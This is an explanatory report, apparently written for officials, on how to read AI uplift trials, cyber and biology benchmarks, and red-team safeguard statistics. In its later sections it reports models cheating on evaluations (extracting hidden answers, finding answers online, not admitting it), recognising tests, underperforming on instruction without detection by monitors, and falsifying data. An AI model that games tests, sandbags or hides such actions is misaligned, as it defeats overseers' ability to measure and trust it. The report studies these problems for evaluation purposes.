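RAND asked teams to plan a biological attack and had the plans scored for viability. Vaccaro and colleagues list 15 teams, with four to six in each condition. Teams with an AI model scored 0.94 times as high as teams without one, and the difference was not statistically significant. The published overall score does not show the operational advantage that Casagrande had described to the Senate forum, though such an advantage could be lost in an average over the whole plan.

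OpenAI's trial had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. In each group, 25 people used only the internet and 25 also used GPT-4. They worked on research tasks related to creating a biological threat, and OpenAI measured the accuracy, completeness and originality of their answers, how long they took and how hard they found the work. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 higher, but OpenAI reported that the differences were not statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues put the overall ratio at 1.15.

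The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed this reading soon afterwards, arguing that OpenAI's strict statistical correction had hidden a worrying improvement among the experts. OpenAI had made many comparisons, so it required stronger evidence for each. Under the usual method, the Bonferroni correction, a researcher who makes ten comparisons requires a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model has no effect.

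There are arguments both for and against correcting for multiple comparisons. If a model has no effect and researchers make ten independent comparisons without correction, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A company that reported every such result would frighten people for no reason. But Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in this field missing a real uplift is worse than raising a false alarm, and they recommend publishing both the corrected and the uncorrected figures.

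The size of the trial matters more than the dispute. With 25 people in each group, researchers are likely to detect an effect only if it is large, roughly 0.8 standard deviations or more. OpenAI's result was therefore compatible with a moderate uplift for experts, whichever rule one uses. The trial tested GPT-4, so its result is also now mainly of historical interest.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

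Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested physical work on a larger scale. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

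The participants had five tasks, which together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus, and measure RNA. The researchers gave them goals and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions. Whoever judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The trial's main question, registered before it began, was how many people would complete the core sequence of cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

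On most other measures, the people with models did somewhat better. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of the people with models got through. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent tests would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four.

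Because so few people completed the sequence, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end matches that of the main result by coincidence. On this estimate, there is about an 85 per cent chance that AI helps at least a little. But the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered beforehand.

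The trial's main result can't support clearing a model on the grounds that AI gives novices no uplift. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but the task turned out to be far harder. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The confidence interval allows for a true success rate with AI from about 2 to 17 per cent, compared with 6.6 per cent without. To detect a doubling from 6.6 per cent reliably, the researchers would have needed roughly 300 people in each group.

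The trial can't support a claim of dangerous uplift either, though someone who wants to restrict a model could quote the factor of 1.4 as evidence for one. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and even a true factor of 1.4 would apply to laboratory tasks, not to making a weapon. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials and simplified the DNA work, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. An attacker would have to do all of that. A model might help more with these missing parts, such as planning and buying, than with the handiwork the trial measured, but these data can't show whether it would.

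The trial shows fairly well that, in mid-2025, the models did not make this work easy for novices. The upper limit of the pooled estimate makes a fivefold improvement on a typical task unlikely. By then the leading model was already outperforming 94 per cent of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, but very few people with access to models of that class could finish the sequence.

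This seems to be partly because practical skill is hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because they could watch somebody's hands. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants may not have used the models well, either. Two-fifths of the group with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of sick cells might have got them a better answer. People who used the models more did not succeed more often at cell culture.

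A second trial shows the gap between knowledge and skill especially clearly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The models were mostly of the same generation as those in Hong and colleagues' trial. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

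The models often did better alone than the novices who were using them. Much of the measured uplift may therefore have come from people passing on what a model told them, which works for tasks on a computer but doesn't help with physical lab work. The trial was also smaller than Hong's, with 57 participants, ten of whom did most of the written questions. The two trials differ in too many ways to subtract one result from the other. But an official who hears that AI makes novices "four times better at biology" should ask whether the novices did any lab work.

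Hong and colleagues received some funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up, and consulted it about the design. The Forum has an interest in reassuring results. The researchers took substantial steps to guard against bias, registering the main outcome and not letting the assessors know who had used AI. A more serious limitation is that GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks of the trial, and every model in it is now old. Nobody seems to have published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models.

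### How developers decide when the evidence is unclear

Developers can't wait for a decisive trial before each release. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, which included tighter protection for the model's weights and filters for requests related to biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the company's threshold for help with such weapons, but it applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule this out.

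Zhang and colleagues name Anthropic's uplift trials, in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, as one factor in the decision. Vaccaro and colleagues report that people with Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as those without a model, a statistically significant difference. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, the ratio was 1.7, which was not significant, and Anthropic released that model under its ordinary safeguards. Sonnet 4 may well have helped too, since a small trial can fail to confirm a real effect, and the trial may have been unable to distinguish the two models from each other.

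Opus 4 was also one of the models available to Hong's participants, with the filters off. Both Hong's result and Anthropic's could easily be right, because Anthropic measured the quality of a plan and Hong and colleagues measured work at the bench. Hong's result therefore need not mean that Anthropic was too cautious. Anthropic's precaution also restricted customers fairly little, since they could still use Opus 4 for nearly everything else. An official who wanted to withdraw a model altogether would need better evidence than Anthropic had.

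By June 2026 Anthropic was more definite. It judged that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could not help well-resourced attackers enough to reach CB-2. That judgement is about people who already have skills and equipment, so a trial with undergraduates neither confirms nor refutes it.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cites an uplift trial and an outside evaluation as showing "no gain in scale, sophistication, and accessibility of harmful activity" over a comparable open model. A trial that finds no difference is good evidence of safety only if it had enough participants to detect one. This trial was small enough for the report to plot each participant's results, and in a trial that size, one unusually able person can change the average.

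Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a better rule for such claims. Before the trial, the developer states the smallest uplift that would be worrying, such as a fivefold one, and recruits enough people to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. Afterwards, it may claim that the model is safe in this respect only if the data exclude that uplift. Under this rule, Hong and colleagues could reasonably exclude a fivefold uplift on a typical task, but not a twofold one. A company whose trial can exclude neither should report that it doesn't know.

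### Slow trials and saturated questions

Uplift trials can be too slow to inform release decisions. Hong's participants finished in August 2025, and the results came out the following February. SecureBio had access to early versions of GPT-5.5 for one week, during which it ran its question sets and several computer-based tasks, and three of its biologists spent about 22 hours in conversation with the models. An official who has to decide about a release within a month can use tests like SecureBio's but not an uplift trial like Hong's.

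Trials also tend to recruit novices, who are plentiful and easy to compare. But a trained biologist with bad intentions is probably more dangerous, and may gain more from a model because she can tell good advice from bad. SecureBio's biologists suspected that GPT-5.5, which tended to give general direction but withhold practical detail, would be of limited use to novices but could still help experienced people see where the difficulties in a project lie. This was their impression from conversations, not a measurement. OpenAI tested experts in 2024, but only on written tasks, and there seems to be no published laboratory trial with experts on a scale close to Hong's.

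Defenders of trials can reply that question sets are quick to run but soon become too easy to separate the leading models, as capture-the-flag exercises have, and never showed whether anyone could do harm. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), examined whether the tasks have become too easy, using a method from educational testing. The method estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from which models solve which tasks. The report found that many tasks no longer give evaluators useful information, but that some hard ones still do, and that models' recent gains are concentrated in those.

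This finding partly restores the value of question sets as evidence, because a higher score on the hard tasks is informative even though a higher score on WMDP mostly isn't. But Ellison and colleagues describe the hard tasks as "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks", and testing that theory would require something like a trial.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose combining the two methods. Researchers would use past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, predict each new model's uplift from its scores, and run a new trial only when the prediction is worrying or needs checking. This would be fast enough for most decisions, but there is very little data to base the predictions on. They found nine public evaluations of how much models help people with harmful tasks, and only five reported enough to calculate a ratio. Those five used different tasks and mostly small groups.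 A formula fitted to them might predict how well people write plans, but there is almost no data for predicting how well they do laboratory work.

A government could keep a laboratory trial ready, with the ethical approval, equipment and scoring rules in place, so that testing a new model required only new volunteers. Each test would still take weeks, and one using a task as hard as Hong's core sequence would need several hundred people. Cell culture would be more practical, because about half the novices managed it without AI, so a trial could detect a large effect with far fewer people.

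## How test conditions change the score

If the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial had had half as many laboratory sessions, fewer of them would probably have succeeded, even with the same models. Heron's score of 62 also depends on the test conditions. The tested copy had its refusals switched off, and the testers chose its tools, its computing limit, the number of attempts and the rule for what counted as success. Under other conditions, the same model might have scored 40 or 80.

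Even careful testers get slightly different results for the same model. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent on ExploitBench in its own assessment, while UK AISI and CAISI scored it at 24 per cent in their joint assessment of Kimi K3. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, but test conditions can move a score much further.

### Effort and computing budget

Elicitation is the effort that testers spend to bring out a model's full ability, through better prompts, tools, more computing time or further training. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe, so a failure is weaker evidence than a success. If Heron takes over a practice network by the intended route, it has the ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have run out of computing time or lacked a standard tool. Testers with a hundred exercises and a deadline usually can't find out which, but an attacker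 targeting one network can keep adjusting the set-up for months.

The best evidence that test conditions change scores concerns the computing budget, which testers usually set as a maximum number of tokens. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests by AISI and another evaluator, Irregular, with far larger budgets than usual. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt let models solve an additional 8 per cent or so of AISI's tasks. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which most criminals could afford.

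AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how the token limit affects a model's time horizon, defined here as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' estimated horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. A government with a threshold of 8 hours would have cleared those models if they were tested at the lower limit, but acted on them if they were tested at the higher one.

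AISI also found that success on its hacking tasks rises by about the same amount each time the token budget doubles. An increase from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a little over four doublings. If each doubling adds 3 percentage points, a model that scores 49 at the lower budget will score about 62 at the higher one.

A low token limit especially affects long tasks. AISI estimates that a model uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on a week's work. No model finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. A low limit therefore cuts short the long attacks that officials most want to know about. It also understates progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. AISI's estimated trend for the past year is about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

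Giving a model more compute doesn't always raise its score much. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that raising the limit on a medical benchmark from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only about 0.3 points. Extra compute seems to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an attack to see if it succeeds. Officials therefore shouldn't assume that every low score would have risen with more compute.

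A test's token budget can also be larger than the attacker described in the threshold could afford. This is less of a problem in practice than it sounds, because even large budgets can be inexpensive. The Decoder reports that a 100-million-token attempt at one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The best reports plot the score against the limit on how much the model can use in the test. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do. A report with a single score should at least give the limit, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was allowed 1 million tokens per hacking challenge by CAISI's own weighted count. Every model had the same limit, which makes the comparison fairer, but the scores probably understate what V4 and its American rivals could do.

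### Tools, feedback and further training

A model can't hack anything without a program that lets it run commands and keep track of its work. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compared two such programs, Codex and Terminus-2, on tasks done by typing commands. OpenAI's models scored much higher with Codex in the standard time, but most of the gap closed when the models had up to 32 times as long. Codex seems to have made the models faster rather than more able. Speed may matter a great deal when the target company's staff are watching the network, but hardly at all otherwise.

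CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. CAISI thinks its prompts, agent program and budget probably explain the difference. When two laboratories disagree about a model, an official should compare their set-ups before suspecting either of bias.

Feedback during the test can also raise a score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, letting models revise their answers added about 9 points without feedback on whether they were right, and 25 with it. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, because an intruder can see whether a stolen password works. It is much less realistic for biology, where a novice may wait days to find out that an experiment has failed. A biology score from a test with instant feedback probably overstates how much the model would help.

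Testers can also train a model further, for instance on examples of successful attacks or to stop it from refusing requests. AISI did not do this in its comparison of open and closed models. Further training matters especially for open-weight models, because anyone with the skill and computing power can do it after release. An official considering whether a company should publish Heron's weights should ask whether the testers tried this. If they didn't, a low score is weak evidence about what Heron could do after others train it further.

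### How the testers count success

When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended almost entirely on the scoring rule. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. The tasks are software work, so the estimate measures general capability, not hacking or weapons capability. It still illustrates the effect of scoring because METR published results under three different rules.

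Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same type of agent program. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR had to decide what to do with such attempts.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
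| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Someone could quote METR's figure of 11.3 hours to argue for clearing Sol, or its figure of 270 hours to argue for restricting it. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

Counting cheating as failure gives Sol no credit for tasks it might have been able to do honestly, while counting it as success gives Sol credit for skills it may not have. Leaving out the cheating attempts meant that METR had no data for several informative long tasks, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other scores OpenAI had shared.

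Scoring rules also matter when nobody cheats. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* counted a task as solved if any of a model's answers was correct. In tests without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks when the researchers counted only the first or the last answer. A user who can't tell which of ten answers is right may gain little from the correct one. An official should therefore look for the exact scoring rule and for scores under at least one other reasonable rule.

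### Shortcuts and leaked answers

METR knew about Sol's cheating, but shortcuts can also inflate a score without the testers noticing. In 2025 CAISI searched its old test logs and found four cases in which GPT-5 or o3 had solved a challenge from Cybench, a public hacking benchmark, by finding the answer online. On another benchmark, several models had satisfied the automated grader by disrupting the target without exploiting the flaw that the task was about, so the inflated score still reflected some real ability. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, though attempts were much more common.

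In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had examined sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tests. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Reading a model's written reasoning only partly helps to detect cheating. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the unauthorised action in 40 per cent of cases.

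AISI's staff read transcripts before the institute publishes a capability result, and they know of no published score inflated by cheating. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare cheating and recommends also using AI tools to search the logs. A report should state how evaluators reviewed the transcripts and whether the model had internet access. If it gives only an automated grader's total, the true score may be lower.

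A model's training data can also contain the answers to a test. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench without its production safeguards, compared with 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the models might have seen the flaws in training, OpenAI also built a version of the test from flaws that had emerged between June and August 2026. A model is less likely to have memorised answers to the newer version, so a much lower score on it would suggest that the original's answers had leaked into the training data.

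Private tests have the same advantage, but their results are harder to compare with those of public tests. On CAISI's private software benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 points, but on the public SWE-bench Verified it trailed by only 5. The difference could arise because answers to the public test leaked, or because the private test is harder or requires different skills.

A leak does not always change the score much. Anthropic found 11 cases of unintended solutions in one version of a web-research test of Claude Opus 4.6, removed the leaks and reran those problems. The model still solved eight of them, and its overall score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent. A critic who finds a leak should therefore also estimate its effect on the score.

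### Tests that have become too easy

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is an example of saturation, which also affects capture-the-flag exercises and many biology questions. If the next model also scores 100, its developer can truthfully say it did no better than Astra, even if it is far more dangerous. Officials who use a marginal standard are especially vulnerable to this argument.

METR has a similar problem with long tasks. The Decoder notes that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, so an estimate of 70 or 270 hours rests on almost no direct evidence.

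Testers sometimes restrict models on purpose, which lowers their scores. AISI explains that without its limit of 2.5 million tokens, the newest models succeed so often on its short hacking tasks that it can't calculate a time horizon. The limit lets AISI compare models over time, but the resulting time horizons understate what the models can do. Officials can use them to judge how fast models are improving, but not to estimate a model's full ability.

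A benchmark may be saturated if several models have nearly the same high score, or if improvements shrink as scores approach the maximum. An official who sees either sign should ask for results on harder tasks before accepting that two models are equally capable.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. It matters most for tests of a model's tendencies, such as whether it deceives users, but it could also affect a capability evaluation if a model deliberately performed badly to look harmless.

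Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6 per cent at the highest setting. In one scenario, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo Research concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, given how often it recognised the tests and how short the testing period was.

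A clean result is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise tests, and how much weaker depends on when it recognises them. Suppose a model would misbehave in 4 per cent of real cases but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises the test in a random half of runs, testers will see misbehaviour in 2 per cent of all runs and still find the problem. But if it recognises the test mainly in scenarios where it would otherwise misbehave, they may see almost none.

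OpenAI tried to reduce this problem by replaying 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the tools. Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of cases, far fewer than in Apollo Research's tests. Astra took 53 per cent fewer seriously misaligned actions than Sol overall, and about 57 per cent fewer when OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model voiced awareness, so voiced awareness doesn't seem to explain the improvement. But this method can't exclude cases in which a model recognised the test without mentioning it. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness, so a future model that mentions tests less often won't necessarily be easier to trust.

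OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform on purpose, could do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect it. This doesn't show that Astra underperforms without instructions, but it does mean that a lack of warnings from the monitors is weaker evidence that a low score is genuine. An official should give less weight to a low score from a model with this ability unless other evidence supports it, such as poor performance after further training meant to bring out the skill being tested.

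Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In a simulated hacking test, UK AISI found that Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and may have attacked partly on the assumption that nothing real was at stake, though UK AISI was still investigating this. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500 runs.

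A useful report states how often the model said it suspected a test, whether the testers could read its reasoning, and what the result was without the runs in which it said so. If a report includes none of this, officials should be less reassured by a clean result.

### The tested version and the released version

Outside evaluators often test a model before its developer has finished it. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra, and in AISI's tests, the success rate on The Last Ones doubled between two versions of Mythos Preview. Later versions are usually more capable, so an early test tends to understate the released model's abilities. But AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the task set. An official can't assume that a later version keeps every ability or every weakness.

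Safeguards can change a score more than the model's stage of development does. Scores from tests with the filters off, such as those of the American models in the Kimi K3 assessment, overstate what a customer could easily get. Refusals can cause the opposite problem. *Beyond Success Rate*, a comparison of models on attack and defence, has no Cybench score for Claude Fable 5 because the model refused the tasks. A score of zero might have led readers to conclude that Fable 5 couldn't hack.

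A test report should give the exact model version, the date of the test, and which safeguards were on. If the developer has since changed the model or its safeguards, an official should ask for at least a partial retest.

### Two reports on Heron

Suppose the government has announced that it will restrict any model that can complete at least 60 of the laboratory's 100 exercises. Heron's maker reports a score of 41 and concludes that the model is safe, while a security contractor using the same exercises reports a score of 83 and concludes that the model is a dangerous weapon.

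| Condition | Maker's report | Contractor's report |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Released product, with refusals | Copy with refusals switched off |
| Budget per attempt | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
| Attempts per exercise | One | Five, and one success is enough |
| Internet access | No | Yes |
| Transcript review | Full | None |
| Score | 41 | 83 |

The government laboratory changes the maker's conditions one at a time. Switching off the refusals raises the score from 41 to 49, and then increasing the budget raises it to 62, the laboratory's original result. Allowing five attempts raises it to 77. The remaining 6 points in the contractor's score come from exercises that Heron solved by finding the answers online. The contractor didn't notice because nobody had read the transcripts.

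Neither company has lied, and the official doesn't have to average their scores. The threshold concerns what Heron can do, so the official should use results with refusals turned off and with the larger budget, which an ordinary attacker could afford. The 6 points from leaked answers shouldn't count. That leaves a score of 62 for an attacker who gets one chance and 77 for one who can fail unnoticed and try again.

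A score of 77 is well above the threshold, but 62 is too close to 60 for a test of this size to show whether the model is really over it. The government should have specified the number of attempts when it set the threshold. Since it didn't, the official has to decide which attacker the rule was meant for and should explain that choice openly. The maker's score of 41 is still useful evidence of how much an ordinary customer could do with the released product on one attempt and a small budget.

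## How much a passed or failed safeguard test proves

Suppose Heron's maker fixes the faults behind the fourteen harmful answers and then sends Heron 520 new harmful requests, all of which it refuses. The maker announces that its testers found no harmful outputs, and an official has to decide how reassuring this is. A model that fails only occasionally may pass a test of this size by luck. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much such a result can show.

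### What a clean sheet rules out

If a model gives harmful answers to a share *p* of requests, and each request is an independent trial, the chance that it gives none in *n* requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model with a true rate of 0.57 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of giving no harmful answers to 520 requests, and a model with a higher rate would have a smaller chance. Zero harmful answers in 520 requests therefore gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate of about 0.57 per cent, or one in 174. Dividing 3 by the number of requests gives nearly the same figure.

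A bound of 0.57 per cent may be low enough for insults but not for instructions that help someone build a weapon. If people sent Heron a million harmful requests a year, that rate would mean 5,700 harmful answers.

Kaur calls a clean result from an unsafe model a "false certification". AdvBench, a widely cited public set of harmful requests, has 520 entries. If an unsafe model complies with 1 in 1,000 such requests, the chance that it refuses all 520 is 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59 per cent. Testers would need about 3,000 requests to reduce that chance to 5 per cent, but the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100.

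Results that include failures are uncertain too. Heron's original 14 harmful answers in 200 are compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 11.5 per cent. The same applies to capability evaluations. When Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the 95 per cent interval for its true success rate was about 7 to 65 per cent. For the later version, which finished it in 6 of 10, the interval was about 26 to 88 per cent. The intervals overlap so much that these results alone don't show that the later version was better.

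### How far a result should change an official's mind

An upper bound shows which rates are still plausible, but not how much more the official should now trust Heron. For that, Kaur uses a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a result is if the model is dangerous than if it is not. A ratio of 1 is no evidence, and a ratio below 1 is evidence of safety. For a clean sheet, the ratio is

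[(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ

where *p*ᵤ is the rate of harmful answers if the model is unsafe, *p*ₛ is the rate if it is acceptably safe, and *n* is the number of independent requests.

Suppose an unsafe Heron would give harmful answers to 1 request in 1,000 (*p*ᵤ = 0.001), and an acceptable Heron to 1 in 2,000 (*p*ₛ = 0.0005). Dividing 0.999 by 0.9995 and raising the result to the power of 520 gives about 0.77. The official multiplies the odds that Heron is unsafe by this number. If the odds were even before the test, they are now 0.77 to 1, so the probability that Heron is unsafe has fallen from 50 per cent to about 44 per cent.

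The same result, no failures in 520 requests, would be much more convincing for a more common harm. If an unsafe Heron would fail on 1 request in 100 and an acceptable one on 1 in 200, the likelihood ratio is 0.07, and the probability that Heron is unsafe falls from 50 per cent to about 7 per cent. It falls this far because an unsafe model would probably have failed several times in 520 requests.

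In the table below, which uses Kaur's figures, an acceptable model always fails half as often as an unsafe one.

| Failure rate of an unsafe model | Chance that it passes 520 requests | Likelihood ratio of a clean sheet | Requests needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.97 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 0.997 | 460,514 |

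A test set the size of AdvBench can therefore certify that a model rarely does something that unsafe models do once in a hundred requests, but not something they do once in ten thousand. If testers can run at most 100,000 independent requests, even a model that passes all of them can't have its odds of being unsafe halved once the rate of harm in unsafe models is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that help with biological or chemical weapons is that rare, because nobody has good estimates of the true rates. But if it is, a benchmark ten times bigger might still provide almost no evidence of safety, and officials should ask for another kind of evidence.

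The ratio also depends on the failure rate the official would accept. If only a model that never fails is acceptable, *p*ₛ is zero, and a test with no failures in 520 requests has a ratio of 0.59 instead of 0.77 when the unsafe rate is 1 in 1,000. How large a change in the odds to require is a separate question that depends on how serious each kind of mistake would be.

Testers can sometimes get more evidence from the same number of requests by using a more sensitive scoring rule. If they count partly harmful answers as failures, as well as fully harmful ones, an unsafe model will fail more often, so a test with no failures will be stronger evidence that the model is safe.

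### When one failure outweighs a clean sheet

Kaur finds that one failure should count for more than any number of refusals when the harm is rare, but not when it is common. For exactly one harmful output in *n* requests, the likelihood ratio is (*p*ᵤ/*p*ₛ) × [(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ⁻¹.

With 520 requests, an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000 and a safe rate of 1 in 2,000, one failure would multiply the odds that Heron is unsafe by 1.54, while no failures would divide them by only 1.3. If both rates were twice as high, one failure would multiply the odds by 1.19, and no failures would divide them by 1.68. If the safe rate is half the unsafe rate, the two results are equally strong evidence when the unsafe rate is about 1.3 in 1,000. In a larger test, they are equally strong at a lower rate.

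In Kaur's main example, an unsafe model fails 1 in 100 requests, and a test with no failures provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a test with one failure, measured on a logarithmic scale. At that rate, both results are evidence of safety. In 520 requests, an unsafe model would fail about five times and an acceptable one two or three times, so one failure is fewer than the official should expect from either. The example therefore doesn't show that a test with no failures can cancel out someone else's alarming discovery.

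A single failure can also be evidence that the product can be made to give the harmful answer at all. If testers reproduce the failure, and their procedure would produce a false alarm only 5 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.05, or 20. Hundreds of refusals are hardly evidence that the answer can't be obtained. For a harm where one good answer could be enough, such as a workable weapon design, the official may care more about whether the answer can be obtained than about how often it appears. Kaur warns against comparing this ratio directly with the ratio for a test with no failures, because the two concern different hypotheses.

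### Requests that are not separate trials

The formulas treat the 520 requests as separate trials, but benchmark developers often write many requests from a few templates. In an extreme case, Heron's maker might write 52 requests and reword each one ten times. If Heron always responds the same way to all ten versions, the test has only 52 separate trials, and the upper bound after a test with no failures is 5.6 per cent instead of 0.57 per cent.

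Versions of a request usually have similar but not identical effects. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of unrelated requests by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average group size and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 requests provide about as much information as 153 unrelated ones. Kaur describes this as an approximation, but any positive correlation makes false certification more likely.

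Collecting several responses to the same request causes a related problem. In 2023 Anthropic reported that Claude 2 had given a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 requests, a rate with an exact 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. But Anthropic had collected five responses to each request, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. Kaur points out that nobody can calculate from the published figures how often a user would get a harmful response, and a decision about release depends on that rate.

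Even a test with 520 unrelated requests only shows how the model handles similar requests. Kaur compared AdvBench and another public benchmark with 9,089 messages that people had sent to chatbots. The benchmark requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. This is weaker evidence against the benchmarks than it sounds, because the messages came from ordinary use and adversarial tests are meant to imitate attackers. Nobody seems to have published a large collection of real attacks for comparison.

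### Why a whole campaign is one trial

Skilled testers change their approach as they learn what a model refuses. Suppose an expert spends a day sending Heron 100 messages, choosing each one after reading the last reply. Kaur counts this whole adaptive campaign as one trial. The expert may have spent all 100 messages on the same mistaken idea, and another expert with a better idea might have succeeded on the third message. A second trial would require a different tester, or the same procedure restarted without anything learned from the first. Officials also cannot work out the number of trials from the hours spent testing, such as the thousands of red-team hours that Anthropic claimed for Claude Fable 5.

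One campaign can still be strong evidence if the testers are good at telling weak safeguards from strong ones. The table below shows three hypothetical teams that each break weak safeguards 90 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratios compare weak safeguards with strong ones.

| Team | Success against weak safeguards | Success against strong safeguards | Ratio if the team succeeds | Ratio if the team fails |
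|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 9 | 0.11 |
| B | 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 0.67 |
| C | 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |

If Team A fails to break Heron, the odds that Heron's safeguards are weak fall ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 requests without a failure to provide as much evidence, assuming weak safeguards fail on 1 in 1,000 requests and strong ones on 1 in 2,000. Team C's results provide no evidence, because it succeeds equally often whether the safeguards are weak or strong. A press release could truthfully report that either team had "a 90 per cent attack success rate" against a weakly protected product, even though only Team A's results are informative.

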